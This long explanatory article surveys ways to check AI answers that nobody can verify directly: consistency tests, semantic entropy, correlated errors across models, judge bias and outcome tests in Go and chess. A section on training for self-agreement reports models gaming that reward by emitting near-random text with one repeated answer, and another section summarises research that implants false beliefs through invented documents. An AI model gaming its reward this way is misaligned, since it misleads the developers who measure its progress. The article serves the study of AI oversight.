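The water authority's engineers could run a small version of this test by writing down what the pressure-wave theory implies for plastic pipes, then asking the AI about plastic pipes in a new session. If its answer contradicts the theory, the theory doesn't fully describe how the AI makes its recommendations. If its answer agrees, the theory probably predicts how the AI will answer, but the theory and the new answer could both still be wrong about the pipes.

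### What a correct answer adds to its explanation

Suppose the engineers give the theory a 30% chance of being true. If it is true, they expect the new schedule to have a 90% chance of working. If it is false, they still give the schedule a 60% chance, because the AI may have found a useful pattern and misdescribed it. The schedule's success then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and raises the theory's probability only to 39%. The ratio would be higher for a faithful explanation, because the schedule would then be less likely to work if the theory were false.

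A more useful test separates the theory from its rivals. The engineers could fit devices that start the pumps gradually, while keeping the old schedule and the same average pressure. There should then be fewer bursts if the theory is true, but probably not if lower pressure explains the earlier success. Suppose the chance of a drop in bursts is 90% if the theory is true and 10% if it is false. If the two tests are conditionally independent, a drop would raise the theory's probability from 39% to 85%.

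This test works even if the AI invented the theory after choosing the schedule, because it examines the pipes rather than the AI. Another test is to teach people the theory. If it is true and useful, they should do better on cases they haven't seen. Researchers have tried this with chess concepts taken from AlphaZero. Until a theory passes such a test, the neighbouring town has more reason to try the schedule on a few streets than to redesign its pumps around the explanation.

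## Tests of whether a model answers consistently

In one consistency test, engineers ask an AI about plastic pipes in a new session and compare the answer with the AI's earlier theory of pipe bursts. They can see whether the two contradict each other without knowing how plastic pipes behave.

Fluri and colleagues turned this idea into a general method for questions whose answers nobody can check. The tester looks for related questions whose correct answers must fit together in a known way, whatever those answers are. In symbols,

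if P(x₁, x₂, …) holds, then Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …) should hold

Here x₁ and x₂ are questions, and f(x₁) and f(x₂) are the model's answers. P is a relation between the questions, such as "x₁ is whether an event will happen, and x₂ is whether it won't". Q is the relation that the correct answers must have when P holds, such as "the two probabilities add up to 100%". A person has to be able to verify both relations, but doesn't have to know the correct answers. If P holds and Q fails, at least one of the model's answers is wrong.

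### Chess positions, forecasts and bail decisions

Fluri and colleagues applied the method to Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any person. Leela scores a position from −1 (a loss for the player to move) to 1 (a win). If White and Black swap positions, the score for the player to move should stay the same. Rotating a board with no pawns and no castling rights shouldn't change the score either, because only pawn moves and castling depend on direction.

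The forecasting tests used two OpenAI models from 2023. In the legal tests, GPT-3.5-turbo judged whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects based on their criminal records, then judged again after the records were made better or worse.

| Test | What should hold | Model | How often it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players swap positions | Same score | Leela | 0.4% of positions differed by over 0.05, and 0.01% by over 0.25 |
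| Board without pawns rotated or mirrored | Same score | Leela | 20.2% differed by over 0.05, and 0.6% by over 0.25 |
| An event and its negation | Probabilities add up to 100% | GPT-3.5-turbo | 52.6% of pairs were off by over 20 points |
| An event and its negation | Probabilities add up to 100% | GPT-4 | 10.9% of pairs were off by over 20 points |
| Worse criminal record | Refusal of bail doesn't become approval | GPT-3.5-turbo | 5% of suspects (78) |

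Leela's large contradictions are rare but can matter. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning. After Black played Leela's recommended move, the estimate fell to 0%, because the move let White force checkmate. An amateur who couldn't judge the position could still see that one of the two estimates was badly wrong.

The number of contradictions found also depends on how hard the tester looks. A program that evolved chess positions to make Leela contradict itself found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling. In another legal test, a model judged whether cases involved a human rights violation. Its verdicts rarely changed when the researchers reworded a random fact, but half of its "no violation" verdicts flipped when they reworded the fact the model weighted most. A few casually chosen questions about plastic pipes would therefore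 be a weak test of the AI's theory.

### Giving 60% to both sides of a bet

Suppose a model's estimate is a 60% chance that a certain water main will burst this winter. In a separate session, it gives a 60% chance that the main won't burst. By these estimates, 60 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the main bursts, and also for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. Someone who trusts the model and buys both tickets spends $1.20. Exactly one ticket will pay $1, so they lose 20 cents whatever happens.

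Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used this kind of sure loss to measure inconsistency. They imagined an automated betting market that takes its prices from the model's probabilities, and calculated how much a trader could be certain of winning from it. If the model gives probability a to an event and b to its negation, the guaranteed profit is

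−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

The measure is zero when a and b add up to 1. It is about 0.04 for 60% and 60%, and about 0.01 for 50% and 60%. Paleka and colleagues chose this last value as the limit for passing. The measure is 0.06 for 89% and 1%, which also miss a total of 100% by ten points. This score is higher because a 1% chance and an 11% chance imply very different odds.

On questions from forecasting websites, OpenAI's 2024 reasoning model o1-mini exceeded the inconsistency limit for 58% of events paired with their negations and 56% of reworded questions.

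### Does a consistent forecaster forecast better?

Paleka and colleagues compared consistency with accuracy, which they measured by the *Brier score*. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25.

Less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate. For questions from forecasting websites, the correlation was 0.62 or 0.85, depending on how the researchers measured inconsistency. For questions based on news articles, it was 0.49 or 0.66. The best single check, whether conditional probabilities fitted together, had a correlation of up to 0.92. The negation check had a slightly negative correlation on the news questions. Part of the overall pattern arises because more capable models do better at most things. Even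 scores on a general knowledge exam had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with accuracy on the two sets of questions.

These correlations compare forecasters, so they could help the water authority choose between two models, but they don't show that a model's consistent answers are its correct ones. Making a forecaster more consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove one kind of contradiction, its accuracy didn't reliably improve. They also point out that a model can pass the negation and rewording checks by answering 50% to everything.

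Newer models still contradict themselves. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models did very well on simple consistency checks across possible outcomes of a single event, such as whether bitcoin would end 2026 above $200,000 or above $220,000. But when Yuan, Alur and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 about related events separately, they found frequent contradictions (*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, 2026).

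An example from Yuan and colleagues shows why inconsistent forecasts are hard to repair. A model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The second outcome can't be more likely than the first, so a simple repair sets both forecasts to 45%. This improves both if the true chances are 50% and 40%, but if they are 40% and 30%, it makes the first forecast worse when it had been exactly right.

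They then trained a small model to revise groups of related forecasts after reading the reasoning behind each, and compared it with other methods.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in contradictions between outcomes that should add up to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |
| The same, without a training reward for consistency | −9.7% | −52% |
| The same, without the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% |
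| Smallest change that removes every contradiction | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1, told to make the forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% |

The two methods that removed every contradiction improved accuracy only slightly or made it worse. Most of the improvement came from reading the reasoning, and rewarding consistency made no significant difference to accuracy. Contradictions are therefore most useful for showing where to look for an error. An engineer who finds two incompatible answers about pipe bursts will learn more by comparing the evidence behind them than by averaging them.

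### Rewording the question

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested whether 13 models, including GPT-4.1 and several open models, gave consistent answers when factual and mathematical questions were reworded. One AI wrote the rewordings, and two automatic filters discarded any that changed the meaning. People checked about 1,250 pairs and judged that 92–98% asked the same thing. The researchers also turned off the random element in the models' choice of words, so any difference between answers came from the wording of the question.

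Rewording the questions usually changed overall accuracy by no more than 5 percentage points. But for up to 23% of questions, it changed whether the model's answer counted as correct, and up to 47% of the groups of equivalent questions received conflicting results. Overall accuracy hides these changes because gains and losses cancel out, as when rewording makes ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right.

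*What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) found the same pattern in four models that answer questions about images of tissue samples. Rewording the questions had no measurable effect on accuracy but changed 8–23% of the answers. A hospital that looked only at accuracy would miss that a patient's diagnosis might change if the doctor rephrased the question.

A claim that fails a rewording test may still be true. Faghih and colleagues found that models often answered at least one version of a question correctly, so they had some of the relevant knowledge but didn't use it reliably.

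### Measuring the spread of meanings

A model's answers can also vary when the question stays the same, because models choose words partly at random. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) used this variation to detect "confabulations", a term they use more narrowly than usual to mean arbitrary wrong answers. For example, a model asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets sometimes named the right variant and sometimes a similar one.

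Their method first asks the model the same question ten times. A second program then groups the answers by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about the capital of France. Finally, the method measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. (The full version weights each answer by the probability the model gave it, but simple counting works about as well.) If the engineers ask ten times what is causing the bursts and always get the same explanation, the entropy is 0. If six answers blame the pump starts, three blame frost and one blames traffic, it is 0.90. Ten different explanations would give 2.30.

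Semantic entropy was higher for the wrong answer in 79% of randomly chosen pairs of one right and one wrong answer, on average across 30 combinations of models and tasks. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time, and the figure for ordinary entropy, which is affected by differences in wording, was 69%. To check longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues split biographies written by GPT-4 into separate claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and asked GPT-4 those questions. The engineers could do the same with the AI's twelve-page explanation to find which details change from one session to the next.

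Semantic entropy can raise false alarms, as when it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as conflicting answers. More seriously, it can't detect an error the model makes every time, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared wrong answers that a model repeated in all 15 further attempts with wrong answers that varied. Semantic entropy was higher for the varying errors than for correct answers 82–92% of the time. For the repeated errors, the figure was 36–54%, about as good as guessing or worse.

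Larger models made fewer errors that varied from one answer to the next, but they made about as many repeated errors, or slightly more. If this continues, repeated questioning will reveal a shrinking share of strong models' mistakes.

### An audit of 265,000 answers

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports a large test of whether agreement among a model's answers is a good sign that they are correct. Fifty-three members of a graduate computer science course tested three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a model family from 2025. They asked each question 50 times and recorded the model's self-consistency, the share of answers that matched its most common one. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options each, and from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

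A model's most common answer was more likely to be correct when its self-consistency was higher, but the correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59. The correlation was weakest for the full GPT-4.1 on GPQA. That model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the questions, and 48% of those answers were wrong.

| Model on GPQA | Most common answer correct | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Wrong answers among those | Likelihood ratio of high agreement |
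|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% | 50% | 1.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 62% | 36% | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 58% | 59% | 28% | 1.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 48% | 1.2 |

When GPT-4.1 strongly agrees with itself, the chance that its answer is correct rises only from 48% to 52%. Ding suggests that later stages of training may make a model settle on one answer without making that answer more accurate, but does not test this explanation.

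Some of the agreement depended more on the order of the options than on the science. Ding shuffled the options on 48 of the questions, and GPT-4.1 kept the same majority answer across the different orders only 56% of the time, compared with 35% for the mini version. The models also chose option D less often than the others, regardless of its content. A model that favours certain positions can give the same letter 50 times in a row and still change its answer when the options are reordered.

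The students wrote their own prompts and didn't record exactly which version of each model they used, so Ding repeated part of the test with recorded versions. GPT-4.1's answers were again more consistent than GPT-4.1 mini's (89% against 82%), although both models were right 48% of the time. A few of the GPQA questions may have wrong official answers, which would make the models look less accurate than they are.

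Ding then tested three newer models from Anthropic on 48 GPQA questions, asking each question ten times. Claude Opus 4.7 had high agreement on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. For the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6, 20% of high-agreement answers were wrong. The likelihood ratios are about 1.3 for Opus and 2.3 for Sonnet. The most self-consistent model was again not the most accurate, though 48 questions are too few for precise figures and Anthropic has since replaced these models.

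Asking a second company's model is not a fully independent check, because models from the two companies also shared some confident errors. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option on 10 of 14 questions, or 71%. Ding estimated that chance and the models' preferences for certain answer letters would produce 38% agreement. The overlap between GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 was similar (10 of 15), but the overlap with Opus 4.7 (6 of 12) could be due to chance.

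Agreement still saves effort. In Ding's data, stopping once the answers had clearly converged took 60% fewer attempts and produced the same error rate. Stopping is reasonable even when the answer is wrong, because further attempts would only repeat it.

### False beliefs that survive questioning

If a model's answers contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, but consistent answers can still all be wrong.

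In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) deliberately gave models false beliefs. For each false fact, such as that people usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, they trained the open model Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents that treated that fact as true. They then tested whether the model used the false fact when it came up indirectly, for example when writing software for an oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance costs.

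Models trained in this way usually applied the false fact in such tasks. They also kept most of the false facts when the researchers told them that their training had included something false and asked them to reason from first principles. In four-turn debates, another AI pointed out contradictions, and the trained models often defended the falsehood with details from the invented documents.

Training a model to accept a false claim worked less well when the claim conflicted with basic knowledge. A model trained to accept a false law of gravity used it in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Consistency tests are therefore better at exposing an isolated falsehood that clashes with much of what a model has learned than one that many texts support. They would be less likely to expose a popular but mistaken theory of pipe bursts that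 textbooks and manuals repeat.

An empty doctrine can pass a consistency test even more easily, because it may not imply anything definite enough to contradict. If an AI attributes every burst to "an imbalance in the rhythm of the network", it can give that answer in any wording and for any pipe. The engineers first have to ask what pattern of bursts would count against the doctrine. If the AI can't name one, the consistency of its answers is no evidence that the doctrine is true.

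A genuine insight could fail a consistency test. A model that has found a real flaw in the standard theory may still repeat that theory when a question resembles one in a textbook. The contradiction would correctly reveal an error, but in the textbook answer rather than the new one.

### Training models to agree with themselves

Developers could train models to pass these tests. Fluri and colleagues tried a simple version of this by instructing GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Large contradictions between GPT-4's answers about events and their negations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but large differences between its answers to reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

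Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, went further and used agreement as the only reward. A model answered each mathematics problem 32 times, and training rewarded every answer that matched the most common one. At first this worked about as well as training on the correct answers, but on one set of problems accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as the reward jumped. The model had learned to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question, which earned the maximum reward because its answers all agreed.

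In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a model trained in this way correctly worked out that a sugar solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel. The collapse can be less obvious. In an experiment in *From the Inside Out* (2026), a model's answers became more consistent much faster when it was trained on majority answers than when it was trained on correct ones, but its accuracy didn't improve to match.

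Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping the training early, when accuracy on a small set of problems with known answers peaks. That is practical in school mathematics, but there may be no such set for advice that nobody can check.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain why this training often works. Each training step combines many problems, so if some majority answers are wrong in unrelated ways, their effects largely cancel out, while the effects of the correct answers add up. In five models, replacing the correct answers with majority answers left the overall direction of a training step almost unchanged. Randomly mislabelling up to 30% of the answers as right or wrong also barely changed the direction, but mislabelling the same share by a fixed rule ruined it.

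Wilson and colleagues therefore expect the method to fail when errors share a cause, such as a widespread misconception. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, accepts that they may learn to exploit the developers' measure of consistency. If a model has learned a mistaken theory of pipe bursts from textbooks, rewarding agreement would probably teach it to repeat the theory more reliably, and the engineers would then find fewer contradictions that could reveal the mistake.

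## Measurements of how often different models make the same mistake

If a model makes the same mistake every time the engineers ask, a model from another company may answer correctly or make that mistake too. Ding found that OpenAI and Anthropic models shared some of their confident errors, but tested this on only a few dozen questions. Larger studies have compared hundreds of models.

### How often two wrong answers match

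Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, collected models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, Stanford's Helm and one run by the AI company Hugging Face. They then counted how often each pair of models chose the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected from random choice |
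|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The chance levels differ because Helm questions have three wrong options and most Hugging Face questions have nine. Almost every pair of models chose the same wrong option more often than chance.

Models can easily give the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. The matches therefore don't show that the models learned from each other. But agreement can be weak evidence even when nobody has copied, as in Barnett's chicken example.

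Other things being equal, two models from the same company matched 2 percentage points more often on Helm and 7 points more on Hugging Face. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they matched 13.5 points more often on Helm and 5 points more on Hugging Face. Models from different companies may not be independent either. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two.

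In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) compared 130 models with others from different developers and also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so question difficulty explains little of the trend.

Faulty answer keys could explain some of the shared errors. If 3 of 100 official answers are wrong, two perfect models would give the same correct answers to those 3 questions and be marked wrong, and a study would count these as shared errors. As models improve, faulty keys could account for a larger share of their apparent errors.

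### What a second opinion is worth

These rates help estimate the factor in Goldman's derivation, which is how often a second adviser agrees when the first is right, divided by how often it agrees when the first is wrong. Suppose the second model gives the same answer as the first on 85% of the questions the first gets right, and is also wrong on 70% of those the first gets wrong. If both give the same wrong answer in 60% of these double errors, the second model repeats 42% of the first one's mistakes (0.7 × 0.6). The factor is then 85/42, or about 2.

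| Double errors that match | Mistakes the second model repeats | Factor added by agreement | Chance the first is right after agreement | After disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 23% | 3.6 | 94% | 44% |
| 60% | 42% | 2.0 | 89% | 51% |
| 90% | 63% | 1.3 | 84% | 62% |

In this example, disagreement changes the probability more than agreement does. Disagreement is a useful warning even when the models share most of their errors. In at least one case, a second chatbot's disagreement ended a user's delusion that they had made a discovery.

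Disagreement is a less precise alarm with a large panel, because at least one model usually dissents. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the one most of 100 people had chosen. All nine models gave the same label for 319 of 1,000 sentence pairs, and that label was correct 90.9% of the time. On the other 681 pairs, the majority label was correct only 63.1% of the time. At least one model therefore dissented on about 90% of the panel's mistakes, but using dissent as an alarm would mean rechecking about two thirds of the answers.

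Unanimity had a likelihood ratio of about 3.9 in these results, which is useful but far below what nine independent judges would provide. Kohli calculated that independent judges would be wrong on about 0.02% of the items they agreed on unanimously, compared with the actual 9.1%. *JuryProbe* (2026) tested panels on deliberately corrupted claims, without reference texts to check them against. In its two main tests, the panels reached a false consensus about 3 and 18 times as often as independent judges would.

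### Judges that favour similar models

The engineers might paste the twelve-page explanation into a second model and ask whether it is correct. Goel and colleagues tested whether models are neutral in this role. Nine models judged other models' written answers to difficult questions without seeing the correct answers. The researchers measured how similar each judge was to the model it judged, using multiple-choice versions of the same questions:

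similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree. Two such models, each right 90% of the time, would both be right on 81% of questions, so without a correction for chance agreement all good models would look alike. The measure treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gave to each option.

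Judge models gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy (correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). The researchers point out that these correlations don't prove that similarity causes the higher scores.

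Kim and colleagues found a related bias when they used one model as a judge, treating its answers as the answer key for other models. This overrated less accurate models, because mistakes they shared with the judge counted as correct. It underrated models more accurate than the judge, because their correct answers were marked wrong wherever the judge was mistaken. A weaker model may therefore reject a superhuman insight for the same reason that people can't verify it. A model strong enough to recognise the insight is also more likely to share the mistakes of the model that produced it.

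### Fifteen models vote on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option legal questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure describes groups of failing models rather than pairs, so it isn't directly comparable with the 60% on Helm.

A vote among the 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. If 15 models with the same average accuracy (about 75%) made independent errors, their vote would be right more than 98% of the time.

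At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Manrique and colleagues conclude that the models collectively know the answer but that voting can't recover it. The figure is weak evidence for collective knowledge, because if 15 models guessed at random, at least one would be right on 98.7% of four-option questions (1 − 0.75¹⁵). A reader who can't check the answers also can't tell which dissenting model to believe.

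The vote still did better than 11 of the 15 models, so voting is reasonable when nobody knows which model is best. Some failures also came from flaws in the test. A few of the hardest questions depended on a document that the prompt didn't include, and one option read "thirty percent (10%)".

### The effective number of votes

A formula from survey statistics, which Kohli attributes to Leslie Kish, converts a number of correlated opinions into an equivalent number of independent ones. Let r be the average correlation between two models' errors. If each model's error has variance v, the average of n errors has variance

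v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m independent errors has variance v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Fifteen models with r = 0.6 count as 15/9.4, or about 1.6, independent votes. Adding more models hardly helps, because the total cannot exceed 1/r, which is 1.67 here.

When answers are scored only as right or wrong, the correlation r measures whether models fail on the same questions more often than chance would predict. It doesn't measure how often their wrong answers match when both models fail. Suppose two models each get 20 of 100 questions wrong. If they fail on the same 20 but never choose the same wrong option, r is 1 and the matching rate is 0%. If they both fail on only 4, as independent models would on average, but choose the same wrong option each time, r is 0 and the matching rate is 100%. Putting the 60% from Helm or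 the 87% from Colombian law into the formula as r would therefore be a mistake.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured r for models that judged which of two responses was better. They compared a panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 with ten judges built from five small open models. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports a similar measurement for 21 AI judges that assessed labels for online shopping data.

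| Panel | Judges | r | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, seven model families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues, small open models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, three leading models | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

People's errors appear to be less correlated than models' errors. Kohli estimated that ten human labels count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, though this estimate treats the people as interchangeable.

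More effective votes don't necessarily make a panel more accurate. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the three leading models reached 93.3% accuracy by majority vote. A mixed panel of six leading and five small models had 3.8 effective votes but reached only 91.5%, because some of its members were much less accurate. Kohli's panel did no better than its best member, but the panel in *SynthAVE* outperformed every individual judge.

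### Choosing models that fail differently

A reader choosing a second model needs some way to predict which one will make different mistakes. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for one by testing 38 models on ten sets of questions. Each model answered each question five times. For every two models, the researchers paired each answer from one with each answer from the other, which makes 25 pairings per question, and calculated

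shared wrong answers = pairings with the same wrong answer / pairings with at least one wrong answer

Suppose one model gives the wrong answer X three times and the right answer twice, while another gives X twice, a different wrong answer once and the right answer twice. Pairing each answer from one model with each answer from the other gives 25 pairings. At least one model is wrong in 21 of them, and both answer X in 6, so the measure is 6/21, or 29%. Kim and colleagues' measure would count only the 9 pairings in which both are wrong, giving 6/9, or 67%. The lower figure depends on how often the models are wrong together as well as on whether their wrong answers match.

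Tieman and Markou then subtracted the overlap expected by chance and rescaled the result. Their chance level depended on how often the other 36 models gave matching wrong answers, so two models wouldn't look similar just because they both chose a tempting wrong answer.

The researchers predicted the overlap from the models' responses to 100 unrelated, open-ended prompts. They compared the responses using a compression program, which shortens text by reusing patterns it has already processed. If processing one model's response helps the program compress another's, the two responses share patterns. The researchers removed the part of this similarity that came only from how often each character appeared.

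Pairs of models that shared fewer patterns also shared fewer wrong answers on all ten sets of questions, after the researchers controlled for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The average rank correlation was a modest −0.22. Similarity of meaning predicted almost nothing when they controlled only for accuracy. The corrected overlap was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar, so even the most different models tended to share errors. Tieman and Markou didn't test whether combining dissimilar models makes answers more accurate.

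Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of a leading model and a small open one had a correlation of 0.07, compared with about 0.4 between leading models. But different kinds of models can still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a cheaper kind of model for grading text. On the answers that one such model had graded wrongly with the most confidence, language models made the same mistake 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent.

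### Questions without a list of options

Multiple-choice questions have only a few wrong answers, so two models that both get a question wrong can easily choose the same one. They may be less likely to invent the same theory of why pipes burst, because an invented theory could take many forms.

In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), models translated programming tasks into precise logical descriptions. When two drafts were both wrong, they had the same wrong meaning in 25% of cases on one set of tasks and 10% on another. When the two drafts used different formal languages, the figures fell to 22% and 6%. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examined models' references to code that doesn't exist in the programming language Rust. It found that 55% of the invented module names came from more than one model, compared with 25% of the other inventions.

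Numerical estimates show much more overlap. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 small open models 529 questions that call for a rough estimate. All the models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. Errors had a correlation of 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models. By the formula, 30 answers count as 1.1 independent votes at a correlation of 0.91 and 1.65 at 0.59.

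Averaging 30 answers from one model typically reduced the error by only 1.7%. If the answers had been independent, with no shared bias on any question, the reduction would have been 74–79%. Teams of different models did somewhat better, but none significantly outperformed a team made up entirely of the best model. Discussion made the answers within a team much more alike without reducing the error they shared.

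*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an even higher correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions. Spiro cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical between human forecasters. But forecasting errors can be correlated without any shared misconception, since two forecasters who always answer 50% have identical errors. These models are also several generations old.

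Models that invent an explanation may therefore differ in the details while sharing a general bias. If two models both give old pipes and frost as the cause, they may only be repeating the most familiar explanation. Coincidence is less likely if a second model, working without the first one's answer, identifies the same unusual order of pump starts. The agreement would be even stronger evidence if one model had seen only the repair log and the other only the pressure sensor readings, because a recording error in one set of data couldn't account for both answers.

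The water authority could also measure how often the two models make the same mistake on its own problems. It could take a hundred past bursts whose causes its crews established by digging, remove the findings from the records, and ask both models for a diagnosis. The answers would show how often the second model repeats the first one's correct and wrong diagnoses, and so how strongly its agreement supports a diagnosis. The estimate applies to ordinary bursts, but the models may share more or fewer errors on a theory that no engineer can follow.

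## Outcome tests in games, forecasting and research

Comparing several models' answers won't reveal a mistake they all share. Checking the outcome might, because whether a pipe bursts, for example, doesn't depend on what any model has learned. Predictive success and downstream verification both rely on outcomes. Outcomes are easiest to study in games, which end within hours and have an undisputed result.

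### A move that looked like a mistake

In March 2016 DeepMind's AI program AlphaGo played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. In Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. In the second game, professional commentators at first took AlphaGo's move 37 for a mistake. Hassabis (2026) recounts in *From games to biology and beyond* that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right position for AlphaGo to win. Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, so he is not a neutral source, but many professional players also came to admire the move.

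AlphaGo's win in game 2 is weak evidence that move 37 was good, because AlphaGo won three other games in the match without it. Suppose AlphaGo would win 85% of games after an excellent move 37 and 75% after a slightly bad one. The likelihood ratio in favor of the excellent move is then only 1.13. Later analysis is more informative. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo, a newer program, would have made one other exchange first and then played the same move. AlphaGo began by studying human games and KataGo learned by playing against itself, so KataGo can't simply have picked up the idea from the same human players.

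A strong program could also test the move by playing the position out many times, half the time with move 37 and half with the move the commentators expected. If the true chances of winning were 55% and 50%, it would take about 800 games with each move for the difference to be twice the size of a typical chance fluctuation (the standard error).

The commentators may have misjudged AlphaGo's moves partly because they were looking for moves that would widen its lead. DeepMind built AlphaGo to maximise its chance of winning, whatever the margin. It would choose a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by 20 points, so some of its strongest moves looked timid.

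Two games later, Lee played a move that few people had foreseen. AlphaGo still estimated its chance of winning at about 70%, but within ten moves that estimate had fallen sharply, and AlphaGo lost. People remember move 37 because it worked. To know how often a program's strange moves are good, someone would have to collect all of them, including those that lost games.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

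People can learn from such programs. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021) compared 750,990 moves by 1,242 professional Go players with the moves a program rated best, and found that the players' moves improved after the first public release of an AI Go program. However, the players may have copied good moves without understanding them.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to teach people the ideas behind the moves. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess from nothing but the rules. Before it moves, it explores many possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it judged best with worse ones, and recorded the network's internal activity at each step as a long list of numbers. They then looked for a list of weights, v, that satisfied

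v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the network's activity at step t of the best continuation, and z⁻ₜ is its activity at the same step of a worse one. The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. Such a v measures something that stays higher throughout the best continuation than in the worse one. The method favours lists with mostly zero weights, to keep each concept simple.

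This produces many candidates, most of them familiar or useless. The researchers focused on positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, because an idea learned late in training is likely to be difficult. They then filtered the candidates in two ways.

- **Teachability.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
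- **Novelty.** They tried to rebuild each concept from patterns in the network's activity, first using human games and then using AlphaZero's own. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the better match, which removed another 27.1%.

Fewer than 2 in 100 candidates survived both stages. The novelty filter shows that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than it fits a sample of human games, but a person may still have had the idea before.

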